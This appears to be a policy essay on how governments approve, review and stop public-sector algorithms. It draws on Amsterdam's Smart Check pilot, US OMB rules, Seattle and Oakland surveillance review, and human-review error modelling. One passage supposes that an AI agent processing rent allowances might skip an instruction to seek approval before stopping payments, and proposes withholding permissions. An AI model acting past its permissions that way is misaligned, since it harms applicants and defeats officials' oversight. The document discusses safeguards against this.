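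Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, later said there was "too much emotion in that group" for it ever to support the idea. He may be right that the council would never have agreed, but its argument about proportion did not depend on emotion, and removing variables did not address it. The city was not required to respond to the argument because the council could only advise.

The first serious test came in May 2022. The city ran a year of recent applications through the model, and staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. For Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, Lighthouse Reports gives four measures of the first model:

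| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The figures imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applications in the data merited investigation, against 47 per cent of the Dutch ones. When the underlying rates differ like this, narrowing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The city council had no part in this political choice.

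To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications with real problems, they gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to the rest. Among applications without problems, they did the opposite. The gap by nationality almost vanished. However, Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown, and the city had not checked for parenthood. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned of this kind of problem, where a model could be fair to migrants overall but unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Each further split leaves fewer people in the sample, which makes bias harder to detect.

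The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had the reverse bias and wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

City councillors heard of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. Over the spring and summer, the model processed nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than the old process, probably because its training data was unrepresentative, and a higher threshold could have fixed this. It was also no better at finding the applications that deserved flagging. The bias had reversed, for reasons nobody has explained. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22 per cent more often than men.

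An account on Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports instead that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports published its data, so its account of performance deserves more weight. "Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias analysis, however. If half of the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the men and 14.6 per cent of the women (22 per cent more), the gap would be 2.6 points, with a margin of error of 3.3 points either way. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. (The Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications, which may refer to the employees who checked the flags.) A longer shadow run would have given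 a better answer at no risk to applicants.

De Koning's team wanted about 12 more months. In early November 2023 de Zwart recommended ending the project, and later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city council agreed the following April. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Amsterdam then went back to its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. It has postponed a promised report on that bias several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, complained that the decision was "a bit like no decision". He has a point, but the city was still right to stop a tool that showed no clear benefit.

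### Who makes the decision

Judging by the little research there is, it was unusual for an elected official to make this decision in public. Dankloff and colleagues treated the go or no-go decision as one of ten tasks in the life of an algorithm. For every task except using the finished model, their interviewees mentioned developers more than any other role. Managers supervised the developers but often relied on them to judge bias and risk. One manager said that technical colleagues advise on when a model is good enough, "but it's a bit of a grey area". In several projects it was unclear who made the final decision or on what basis, and interviewees hardly mentioned citizens. The sample is small and Dutch, and the counts of mentions measure influence only roughly because they include complaints that a role was missing. Even so, a manager who cannot question the error rates has to rely on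 the developer's opinion when approving a model.

Some teams return the decision to officials. A contractor building a risk score for a police force told Veale and colleagues that it agreed a target of around 75 per cent accuracy before modelling began. It then built the model with and without sensitive variables, showed the client the difference in accuracy, and let the client choose. Modellers at two tax agencies used simpler methods than they could have, because the people who had to approve and use the systems wanted to understand them.

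Several conditions made it possible for Amsterdam to stop the project. The team had known since the first test that it would lose the project if it could not correct the bias, so it knew what pilot result would count as failure. The findings reached Groot Wassink, an official who had not built the model but would have to defend it. He told the council that "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify. The city had built Smart Check in-house, so it had no long-term vendor fees to pay, and its caseworkers could take over the screening again. Journalists were also watching the project. They had requested the code and documents in January 2023, and the city had provided them.

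Sweden's social insurance agency stopped much later, when it was already using its fraud model on real claimants. Journalists reported in November 2024 that the model was discriminatory. The agency suspended it only after the data protection authority stepped in, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*.

### The US rules for high-impact AI

OMB's M-25-21 is meant to make stopping an AI system a routine duty. It applies to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services. As with Canada's impact levels, the label determines the duties. AI used to decide eligibility for federal benefits is high-impact by default, whether or not an official signs off on the decisions. But the memorandum excludes software that runs only on rules written by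 people, so a US federal system like Robodebt would not be covered.

Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for each high-impact use:

- test the system before deployment, under conditions that reflect real use
- complete an impact assessment
- monitor performance and harm after launch
- train the staff who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
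- take feedback from users and the public, where appropriate

The launch decision is part of the impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official then signs to accept the risk. That official must receive the reviewer's comments, but the reviewer cannot block the launch. OMB also wants agencies to give the power to accept risk to officials at the "lowest appropriate level". This leaves the decision to someone who knows the programme, but a junior official would find it hard to refuse a system that senior managers want. In Amsterdam, the decision instead went up to a politician.

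Agencies can be excused from the practices in three ways. First, the chief AI officer, a senior official whom every agency must appoint, can waive a practice after finding in writing that following it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. Second, an agency can document that a use on the default list is not high-impact. Third, pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, though the agency should still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt out when possible. A pilot like Amsterdam's could have qualified, even though it was the first stage at which a wrong flag could get someone investigated.

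An agency must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not meet the minimum practices. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they complied. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports what 28 of them had done by later that month.

The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed an unfinished monitoring plan and no independent review. The State Department's inventory listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining uses.

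Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft Copilot assistants, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. Reclassifying a system removes all seven duties at once, and the agency that wants the system makes that decision. These decisions may well be correct, since an office assistant is seldom the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights. Waivers were rare by comparison. The one that FedScoop describes, at Energy, dropped the independent review for a document search tool that the department did not class as high-impact anyway.

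The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had published no update. Homeland Security was still using Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and match their faces against a database. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution pointed to reports of vendor contracts for very intrusive tools and said people wanted to know how the department was monitoring them. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology noted that agencies had been working on similar rules since March 2024, under the previous administration. The memorandum leaves it to each agency to switch off its own systems and gives the public no rights they could use to force an agency to do so.

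## Public review before launch

The US rules for high-impact AI allow an agency to launch a system without outside consent. Public review lets outsiders examine a system while the agency can still change or drop it. This review takes four main forms, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Form | What becomes public | Who has a say | Time allowed | Must the agency answer? | Must it obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
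| Consultation (Seattle, 2024) | Draft impact reports, summaries, translations | Anyone | 5 February to 12 April | Yes, in writing | No |
| Advisory committee (Oakland) | Impact report, proposed rules for use, the committee's advice | Nine volunteers | 90 days | The council sees the advice before voting | No |
| Notice and comment (US agencies) | Proposed rule | Anyone | Often 30 days | Yes, and courts can check | No |
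| Vote by an elected body (Cambridge, Massachusetts) | Reports on the system's use, impact and governance | Councillors, at an open meeting | Until the vote | It must supply the reports | Yes |

Cities often combine these. Seattle consults residents first and then puts the system to a council vote.

### Consultation

In a consultation, the agency describes its plan, collects opinions and then decides for itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024) distinguishes a real chance to influence whether and how an agency uses AI from a chance only to give feedback. Feedback alone can be a "procedural smokescreen" for a decision the agency has already made. Residents can find it hard to tell the two apart because both involve a web page, a meeting and a deadline.

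Seattle's surveillance ordinance requires more of city departments than most public consultations do. Before a department can ask the council to approve a technology, it must hold at least one community meeting, take comments and reply in writing, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2017), an advocacy group. In February 2024 the city invited comments on three police technologies: street cameras, a gunshot detector, and a crime centre where staff watch several data feeds on one map. It accepted comments for almost ten weeks and held two one-hour meetings, one at noon and one at 6 p.m.

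Seattle's mayor dropped the gunshot detector on 31 May. The City of Seattle's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register* records the decision but no reason for it, so the public comments may have had little influence.

Camden, a London borough, consulted earlier in the process by bringing together a panel of residents to help write a data charter, a set of principles for how the council should use data. A panel like this can influence a council before any department favours a particular product. But general principles would not have exposed the flatmate error in the rent-allowance software, so residents also need a chance to examine particular systems. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite the charter in support of continuing feedback from the people affected.

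Canada's federal directive recommends consulting affected communities but does not require it, which Karanicolas attributes to cost and logistics. Even when consultation is compulsory, some affected people may be unable to take part. Many workers cannot attend meetings during office hours, and other people cannot come without child care, transport or an interpreter.

### Advisory committees

A standing committee can learn how systems work and remember what an agency promised last time. The Privacy Advisory Commission in Oakland, California, is one of the best-known examples. It grew out of a 2013 plan to link more than 700 cameras, including some at schools and public housing, with licence plate readers and other police data. After protests, the city council cut the plan back, and in January 2016 it made the commission permanent.

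An Oakland department that wants new surveillance equipment must first go to the city's Privacy Advisory Commission, according to a commission meeting packet (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, 2026). The commission studies the likely benefits and harms and recommends that the council adopt, modify or reject the proposed rules for using the equipment. If it makes no recommendation within 90 days, the department can go to the council anyway. Staff must report every year on each approved technology, and the commission can advise the council to keep it, change its rules or end its use.

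The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021) describes the commission's second meeting, in 2016, when police first explained in public how they used devices that imitate cell towers to locate people's phones. Police had been using the devices since 2006. The commission drafted a policy requiring a warrant and yearly reports, which the council adopted. It also uncovered a little-known agreement with the federal immigration agency, and the council later ended that agreement.

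Public review has changed systems as well as disclosing them. When the public works department wanted plate-reading cameras to catch people dumping rubbish, the commission recommended approving them, with a limit on how long the city could keep the data. It also wanted only dumping enforcement officers, not the police, to have access, according to Cities Today.

The commission had a harder time reviewing the police department's own plate readers. Its chair, Brian Hofer, began asking for records in 2019. The department told him to file a public records request, as it would any other member of the public, and then did not hand over everything. In February 2021 the commission advised the council to suspend the readers for two years. Instead, a council committee told the police to supply the documents.

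Some of them arrived that August and showed that the FBI had unrestricted access to the scans, outside the limits in the department's policy. The police also admitted that they had kept scans for two years when their policy allowed six months, and that they had completed no audits for 2016, 2017 or 2018. Hofer sued the city in September under a clause in the ordinance that lets anyone do so.

The city's chief privacy officer, Joe DeVries, blamed missteps and misunderstandings rather than deliberate obstruction by the police. Even if he was right, the commission lacked basic facts about the system it was advising on. Its members were volunteers with no lawyer or investigator, and the one city employee assigned to help them had other duties. Hofer concluded that the model could not work without an inspector general, an official who can examine an agency's data directly.

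The council can also easily override the commission's advice. In October 2025 the commission voted 4–2 against a contract with Flock Safety, which makes plate-reading cameras. The Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025) reports that a council committee then declined to advance the deal, with Carroll Fife and Rowena Brown voting against it. Two commissioners resigned in frustration at elected officials who pressed ahead with surveillance technology despite the commission's concerns, according to Hoodline (2025). On 16 December the full council approved the expansion of the camera network 7–1. Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025) records that Brown now voted in favour and only Fife voted against.

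The objections may still have improved the contract. Particle News' *Oakland council approves two-year Flock deal to expand license plate camera network*, an aggregator's summary, lists amendments that ban sharing data with immigration authorities and require quarterly independent audits. The commission was still reviewing police technology in 2026. That July, a council committee had another police surveillance item on its agenda, and a resident objected in comments on the City of Oakland's *OPD Surveillance Technology* page that the police now wanted more grounds for searching the Flock data.

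Other places have similar bodies. Under Berkeley's city code, the police review commission has 30 days to support a policy, object to it or suggest changes. In England, West Midlands Police takes proposed data tools to an ethics committee of outside volunteers, which advises the chief constable and the elected police and crime commissioner. The committee publishes its minutes, so outsiders can see what changes it requested, but the chief constable can go ahead against its advice. Amsterdam's clients' council could also be overruled when it opposed Smart Check.

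Nobody seems to have published a full count of the systems any of these committees changed or blocked, so it is hard to say whether Oakland's early successes or its later defeats are more typical.

### Notice and comment

US agencies already have a legal procedure for public comment on regulations, and it could cover algorithms too. The agency publishes a proposed rule and accepts comments from anyone. It must then consider the comments and explain how the final rule responds to them. Courts often check whether it did. An agency can reject every comment, but it needs reasons that a judge will accept, which Oakland's commission cannot demand.

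If the city in the rent-allowance example had to follow this procedure, it would publish the rule that the software adds up all income at an address. A tenants' group would object that the law treats flatmates separately. The city would then have to change the rule or defend it in writing, and a weak defence would help the group in court. This works only if the notice describes the rule itself, because the group could not object to a notice that the city plans to "modernise eligibility checks".

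Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban have three criticisms of relying on this procedure for benefits systems, the most serious of which is timing. The law requires rulemaking only in limited circumstances, and it starts after the agency has finalised its plans. By then the agency may have a contract, a budget and a launch date, so it is more likely to accept comments on details than objections to the whole idea, which would require it to write off money it has already spent.

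Their second criticism is that the standard 30 days may be too short for a system that took years to develop. People need time to study the data, the policy assumptions and the business rules, and may need a translator or a technical adviser first. A tenants' group that meets monthly would have one or at most two meetings to learn about the software, find an expert and agree on a response. A longer period would help with this but not with the timing problem, because the agency would still have finalised its plans.

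The third concerns information. Agencies and contractors generally do not have to answer questions from the public, and the documents they create may be uninformative or not covered by public records laws. The two authors therefore want recipients, or an oversight body they can join, to have formal powers, including at least access to information. Any pay for the work should not count against recipients' eligibility for benefits.

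Oakland's experience supports the case for formal powers. Hofer chaired an official commission and had relevant expertise, yet he waited two years for part of the record. A benefit recipient with no official role would probably get less. The police also missed their deadlines and kept using the plate readers, which shows that a right to information needs a penalty for noncompliance. A simple remedy would be to bar the agency from launching a system, or renewing its approval, until it supplies what the body asked for.

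### Approval by an elected body

Only a vote by an elected body gives people outside the agency the power to reject a system. Seattle's ordinance requires departments to get council approval before they acquire surveillance technology, and its use is unusually well documented. The council approved all 30 technologies on the city's register, which range from hidden cameras to a spotting scope for reading electricity meters from a distance.

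The register covers only adopted reports, so a refusal would not appear in it, and its perfect approval rate does not prove that the review is a rubber stamp. Departments may also drop proposals they expect to lose. The gunshot detector never reached a vote, and the city removed its files from the page. The ordinance applied to existing equipment as well as new purchases, and a council will be reluctant to switch off a dispatch system that the fire service already depends on. Still, the record shows that departments that reach a vote can expect to win it.

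Surveillance proposals can win approval despite strong opposition. In September 2025, Seattle's city council considered expanding the police cameras and crime centre it had approved eleven months earlier. Axios' *Seattle expands real-time surveillance tools* (2025) reports that more than 100 people and organisations opposed the expansion at the meeting, and 16 state legislators signed a letter against it. The city's civil rights office called the tools unproven and recommended keeping footage for 7 to 14 days instead of up to 30.

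The council approved the expansion. Seattle City Council's *Council approves pair of public safety technology bills* (2025) notes that the ordinance still allowed 30 days of storage, although police officials limited local storage to five days unless investigators needed the footage. The council had made it a condition of the original pilot that it would evaluate the results in 2026 and 2027.

Opponents won one concession. KUOW's *Seattle expands video surveillance despite public concerns about potential abuse* reports that the council added a 60-day pause to the legislation because members feared that federal immigration officers would obtain the footage. In March 2026, the council voted unanimously to require a 60-day pause in camera and plate-reader data collection tied to immigration enforcement or access to care, according to the South Seattle Emerald's *Seattle City Council Passes Bills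 Limiting Immigration Inquiries, Surveillance Use* (2026).

Most technology in Seattle never reaches the council for a vote, because a city office first decides whether it counts as surveillance. In the last quarter of 2025, the office received 69 requests for review, classed two items as surveillance technology and exempted both (Seattle Information Technology, *2025 Fourth Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report*, 2025). In the second quarter of 2026, it received 105 requests and required a new impact report for fire department drones, the only full review from the 174 requests in those two quarters (Seattle Information Technology, *2026 Second Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report*, 2026).

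Many of the others were ordinary office software, and the office publishes its reasons. But a past approval can cover a new product. The police could get Passware Kit Ultimate, a tool for breaking encryption, without a new report because the council had already approved a category of tools for extracting data from phones and computers. This saves the council from voting on every replacement device. It also means the office determines how much the public gets to review when it decides what counts as a new capability.

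An elected body can go further and ban a whole class of systems. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) prohibits the city from using predictive policing and biometric surveillance technology. An elected body can also weaken the review process. According to Bultman (2026), in *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF*, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors was due to consider a large bill in July 2026 with a provision that would reduce oversight of surveillance technology.

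### Green's two-stage proposal

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) proposes extending this kind of approval to algorithms in general, at least for high-stakes decisions. Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that governments rely on human reviewers without evidence that the reviewers catch errors. The proposal instead puts the burden of proof on the agency, in two stages.

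In the first stage, the agency writes a public report answering two questions. One is whether an algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Some uses should be off limits however accurate the software is, and Green gives facial recognition and predictive policing as examples that many critics would ban. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

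- If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, software can do most or all of the work.
- If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone.
- In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if rigorous research shows that it improves their decisions.

In the rent-allowance example, adding up a couple's income needs no discretion, so tested software could do it. Working out whether two people at one address are a couple often needs a phone call and some judgment. The city could therefore automate the sum and leave that judgment to a caseworker.

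The other question is whether people can oversee the algorithm as the agency plans. Green wants this tested in laboratory experiments before launch, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the system, followed by a plan for monitoring those officials in practice. The city could give caseworkers old applications in which the software wrongly refuses flatmates, and count how many refusals they overturn. If most of the refusals stood, the city could not present its caseworkers as a safeguard.

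In the second stage, the public or a democratically accountable body reviews the report, and the agency may not use the algorithm without approval. Green's model for cities is the 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Departments there report to the council on a technology's proposed uses, impacts and governance, and the council discusses the reports at an open meeting before approving or rejecting the proposal.

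Green suggests a process like notice and comment for state and federal agencies. This part of the proposal is weak because the agency would still make the final decision after reading the comments. A vote by a legislature or one of its committees would be closer to the democratic approval that the second stage is supposed to provide.

Green does not answer the practical objections one by one, but parts of the proposal are relevant to them. The most obvious objection is cost. In 2021 Seattle had three people working full time on its surveillance ordinance, and its chief privacy officer called the work "a slog". The experiments Green proposes would add to that work. The high-stakes threshold is the main answer because it exempts routine software, and Seattle's figures suggest that a threshold can greatly reduce the number of full reviews. As with Canada's impact levels, though, someone outside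 the agency should check how each system is classified.

Delay is also a fair complaint. The Seattle cameras took eight months to go from the start of public comment to a council vote. The city held public meetings in April 2023 on a phone that police throw to hostage-takers so negotiators can talk to them, and the council did not approve it until April 2024. Green points out that experiments with members of the public are quick to run online, but the meetings and the vote take most of the time. A few months' delay is reasonable for software that could wrongly stop thousands of people's rent money, though a year is hard to defend for a hostage phone.

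Green concedes that getting robust public participation "remains an open challenge". People do turn out to comment on police cameras. In May 2026 the Berkeley City Council (2026) set aside three hours for comments, one of them online, on an item that included surveillance approvals. A change to benefits software is less visible, and the people it affects often have less time and money to spare. Paying them to take part, as Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest, would probably raise turnout more than another open meeting.

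Organised groups may also capture the process, since vendors, police unions and campaigners can attend more meetings than an ordinary resident. The closest Green comes to a reply is to argue that agencies and companies already ignore the public when it lacks authority. Before the EU proposed its AI Act, 62 civil society organisations called for bans on certain uses, but the proposal permitted most of those uses, labelling them "high-risk". A binding vote at least gives residents someone to hold responsible.

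But a vote does not protect a minority from a majority that wants the system. One Seattle resident told the council that if surveillance made people safe, the cameras would be going into neighbourhoods such as Ballard and Queen Anne instead of the Chinatown-International District. Outright bans matter because a local majority cannot approve a banned system until the law is repealed.

The last objection is that the public cannot judge technical systems, but residents can contribute without reading any code. When Arkansas used an algorithm to allocate home care, patients realised that the results were wrong while officials and the designers insisted that it was working as intended. Green would open the source code, training data and development process to inspection, which helps experts more than residents. Karanicolas recommends translating the documents into plain language or training community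 representatives to read them.

A city that copied the surveillance ordinances word for word would not cover most of the systems that decide benefits. Seattle's definition covers technology whose primary purpose is to observe or analyse what identifiable people do, and it exempts data that people knowingly and voluntarily provide. The rent-allowance software works from application forms, so it would probably be exempt from review. To apply Green's proposal to it, the city would need a different trigger for review, such as whether the output can cause someone to lose money, care or a home.

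## Human review of individual decisions

After an agency puts a system into use, it can have an official check the output in individual cases. Most policies on human oversight rely on this checkpoint. How many errors it stops depends on which cases reach a reviewer, what the reviewer can see, and whether the reviewer is free to disagree.

### Which cases reach a reviewer

Reviewing every case is the most thorough arrangement, and Canada's directive requires it at its two highest impact levels. It gives a reviewer a chance of noticing any error that shows in a file. But most outputs are correct, and people pay less attention when errors are rare. A caseworker who has agreed with the last 200 refusals may well miss an error in the next one. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes this loss of vigilance as well documented. Its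 *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also warns against assuming that a person and a machine will make up for each other's weaknesses.

Some agencies review only adverse outcomes, such as refusals, cuts and accusations. This focuses staff time on the decisions where mistakes harm applicants most. But this approach misses mistakes in the applicant's favour, which can turn into debts when the agency finds them. It can also miss partial awards. If a disabled person needs 35 hours of home care a week and the software grants 20, the agency might record an approval and send nothing to a reviewer. "Adverse" should include any award below what the person asked for.

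A third option is for the software to refer cases that it scores as risky or uncertain to a human reviewer. This saves a lot of work, but a system can be badly wrong about a case without scoring it as either. The rent-allowance program would add up the flatmates' incomes correctly and flag nothing unusual. The EDPS recommends explicit triggers for review, such as a conflict between declared income and income records. The city could send every address with two unrelated adults to a caseworker, but someone would first have to think of the problem.

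Reviewing a random sample can reveal errors in cases that were not flagged. However, the review usually happens after the decisions have taken effect, and it does not directly help people outside the sample. It is mainly a way to measure the system's performance. The agency should sample enough people from small groups to detect errors that affect them, and should give the results to someone who can change the software.

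Adding random cases that the software did not flag to the ones it did can also keep reviewers alert, because they cannot assume that every file has a problem. The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, suggests this in the consultation draft of *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), its guide for organisations that design human review.

An agency can also have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's output. People tend to hold on to the first information they get, which psychologists call anchoring, and a label such as "potential fraudster" can affect how they interpret everything they read afterwards. In the rent-allowance example, the caseworker would phone the applicant, learn that the two people are flatmates and record a grant before seeing the software's refusal. Even if the caseworker then changed the decision to a refusal, the disagreement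 would be on record.

This method takes about as much staff time as deciding without software, so agencies are likely to use it only for serious decisions or a sample of cases. It also misses mistakes that the person and the program both make, such as those caused by a wrong income figure in the file.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

An AI agent works towards a goal in a series of steps, such as collecting documents, updating a record and sending a letter. A review of the final decision comes too late to undo some of these steps. For example, if an agent emails an employer to check someone's wages, it reveals that the person claimed a benefit. The agency can instead require an official to approve particular actions before the agent takes them.

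Suppose the city used an agent to process rent allowances. It could let the agent open files and draft letters freely, but require an official's approval before the agent contacted a landlord, changed an official record or stopped a payment. These actions are hard to undo or affect people outside the agency. The official would need to see the exact message or amount and the evidence for it, because a request to "proceed with verification" could cover many different actions. The city should also withhold the technical permission to stop payments until the official approves, because the agent might not follow an instruction to ask first.

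Approving an agent's actions one at a time does not check its plan as a whole. Each action can look reasonable even if the agent has overlooked, for example, a tenancy agreement showing two separate tenants. The EDPS similarly notes that a recommendation from decision-support software often rests on several choices the software has already made. Someone therefore has to review the whole case, with a log of what the agent looked at and what it left out. An official who has to approve 40 actions per case will soon approve them by habit, so it is better to require approval for only a few.

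### A model of what review can fix

A hypothetical example shows how the choice of cases and the quality of review together affect the number of errors. Suppose software decides 100,000 cases and gets 97,000 right and 3,000 wrong. A flagging rule sends half of the wrong decisions (1,500) and 10 per cent of the correct ones (9,700) to review. Reviewers fix 60 per cent of the errors they see (900), but they also change 2 per cent of the correct decisions they see (194) to wrong ones.

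Errors left = 3,000 − 900 + 194 = 2,294

The agency has paid for 11,200 reviews and removed 706 errors, less than a quarter of the total. Most of the remaining errors are the 1,500 that never reached a reviewer. If reviewers fix only 20 per cent of the errors they see, they correct 300 but still make 194 correct decisions wrong, so 2,894 errors remain. If they fix less than about 13 per cent, the reviews add more errors than they remove.

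The next table applies the 60 and 2 per cent rates to other arrangements, assuming the software refuses 20,000 applications, 2,000 of them wrongly.

| Cases reviewed | Reviews | Errors fixed | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Every case | 100,000 | 1,800 | 1,940 | 3,140 |
| Refusals only | 20,000 | 1,200 | 360 | 2,160 |
| Flagged cases | 11,200 | 900 | 194 | 2,294 |
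| Random 5 per cent | 5,000 | 90 | 97 | 3,007 |

Reviewing every case makes the results slightly worse, because reviewers spoil 2 per cent of the 97,000 correct decisions (1,940) and fix 60 per cent of the 3,000 wrong ones (1,800). Review reduces errors overall only if *fp* > *s*(1 − *p*), or equivalently *p* > *s* ÷ (*f* + *s*), where *f* is the share of errors that reviewers fix, *s* is the share of correct decisions they spoil, and *p* is the share of reviewed cases that are wrong. Here the threshold for *p* is 0.02 ÷ 0.62, or 3.2 per cent. Only 3 per cent of all cases are wrong, but about 13 per cent of flagged cases are, so reviewing just the flagged cases reduces errors overall.

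The model counts every error equally, but a wrongly refused tenant may lose a home, while a wrongly paid allowance costs the city some money. An agency could reasonably accept more errors in total to prevent the most harmful ones. The model also holds reviewers' performance constant, although reviewers with 100,000 files would probably tire and fix a smaller share of errors than reviewers with 11,200.

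A second reviewer helps less than one might expect. The EDPS describes a "four-eyes" arrangement in which two people assess a case, either one after the other or separately. Suppose that, in the model, two people separately review each flagged case and either can change the decision. They would fix 84 per cent of the errors in those cases and wrongly change about 4 per cent of the correct decisions, leaving 2,124 errors. That is 170 fewer than with one reviewer, for twice as many reviews. This assumes that the two people make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if they have had the same training and read the same file.

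The random sample can reveal what is causing the errors, even though it appears to achieve nothing in the table. If it showed that the flatmate rule caused 800 of the 3,000 errors, one change to the code would remove more errors than the 11,200 reviews. The EDPS warns that agencies may neglect testing because they expect reviewers to catch any errors. In this model, that would leave many errors uncorrected even with fairly good reviewers.

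### What a reviewer needs

A formal power to override an algorithm can fail in practice, as it did in Polish employment offices. Between 2014 and 2019, the offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help each person got. Advisers could change the category. According to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to make changes, and some local managers discouraged or banned them. The staff handbook warned that the system recorded every correction. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites research in which an adviser recalled a trainer telling staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

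A reviewer needs the reasons for an output, since a risk score of 0.5 doesn't show what to check. But reasons alone can make a bad recommendation more convincing. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments using a machine's advice. When the advice was wrong and came with a simple explanation, their choices became significantly less accurate. Reviewers therefore also need the underlying data, so they can check the explanation against it.

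Reviewers may need more data than the software had. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of an empty address field, which software might treat as suspicious when the person has a protected address. A misplaced comma can make an income look fraudulent to software, while a person would recognise it as a typing error. The reviewer should be able to correct the record and, where appropriate, contact the applicant. The design of the screen also matters, because a red risk score suggests guilt before the reviewer has read anything.

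The time needed for review varies by decision, but an agency's budget limits how much is available. In the model above, one full-time reviewer working 1,600 hours a year would have about eight and a half minutes for each of the 11,200 flagged cases. If a proper check includes a phone call and takes half an hour, the agency needs three and a half reviewers. It should calculate its staffing needs before it promises meaningful review, because a daily quota can later reduce the review to a formality.

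Training should cover how the software works and, above all, how it fails. The EDPS cites research suggesting that people are less likely to follow wrong advice if they see examples of it during training. One session may not be enough. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. An agency that tests its reviewers only at launch could therefore overestimate how well they catch errors.

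The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests repeating the test by adding deliberately misleading data or outputs to the normal workload. Airport security uses a similar method, adding fictional threats to X-ray images and telling screeners at once whether they spotted them. An agency that did this would learn its own fix rate, the most important unknown in the model. It must stop the planted errors from reaching real applicants, and it should tell staff that the tests exist, because secret monitoring could make them more reluctant to question the software.

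Reviewers have authority if they can reach a different result from the system's, a power that assessors lost under Australia's aged-care tool. They must also be able to use that power without being punished. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens still wants agencies to check the quality of reviewers' work, which is sensible because people make mistakes and have prejudices. Agencies should check decisions equally whether reviewers accept or override the system's result. If reviewers must justify an override in writing but can accept with one click, busy reviewers have a good reason to accept.

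An agency's goals can also put pressure on reviewers. The EDPS reports a study of 1,400 professionals who made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were no more likely to follow a fair system than an unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests first. Under Robodebt, performance targets encouraged staff to process debt notices quickly. Reviewers under such pressure may not want to correct an error even when they have the information and authority to do so.

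### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The scandal that preceded Amsterdam's Smart Check project involved a human review in which officials did not know what they were looking for. The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and worked out the final entitlement later. From 2013 it used a "risk classification model" to score applications for the likelihood that they contained errors. The model adjusted itself as it processed cases, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs what happened to people with high scores:

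1. The tax authority suspended their payments as soon as the model selected them.
2. An official had to review the application by hand, but could not see what information had produced the score.
3. Officials asked parents for more evidence of their entitlement. Parents who asked what was wrong or missing often got no answer.
4. The official could label the parent a fraudster, however small the error. A missing signature could be enough for the authority to reclaim all the benefits it had paid and stop future ones.
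5. If a parent with the fraud label had received more than €10,000 a year or owed more than €3,000, the authority also recorded intent or gross negligence, without checking. The parent then could not repay in instalments.

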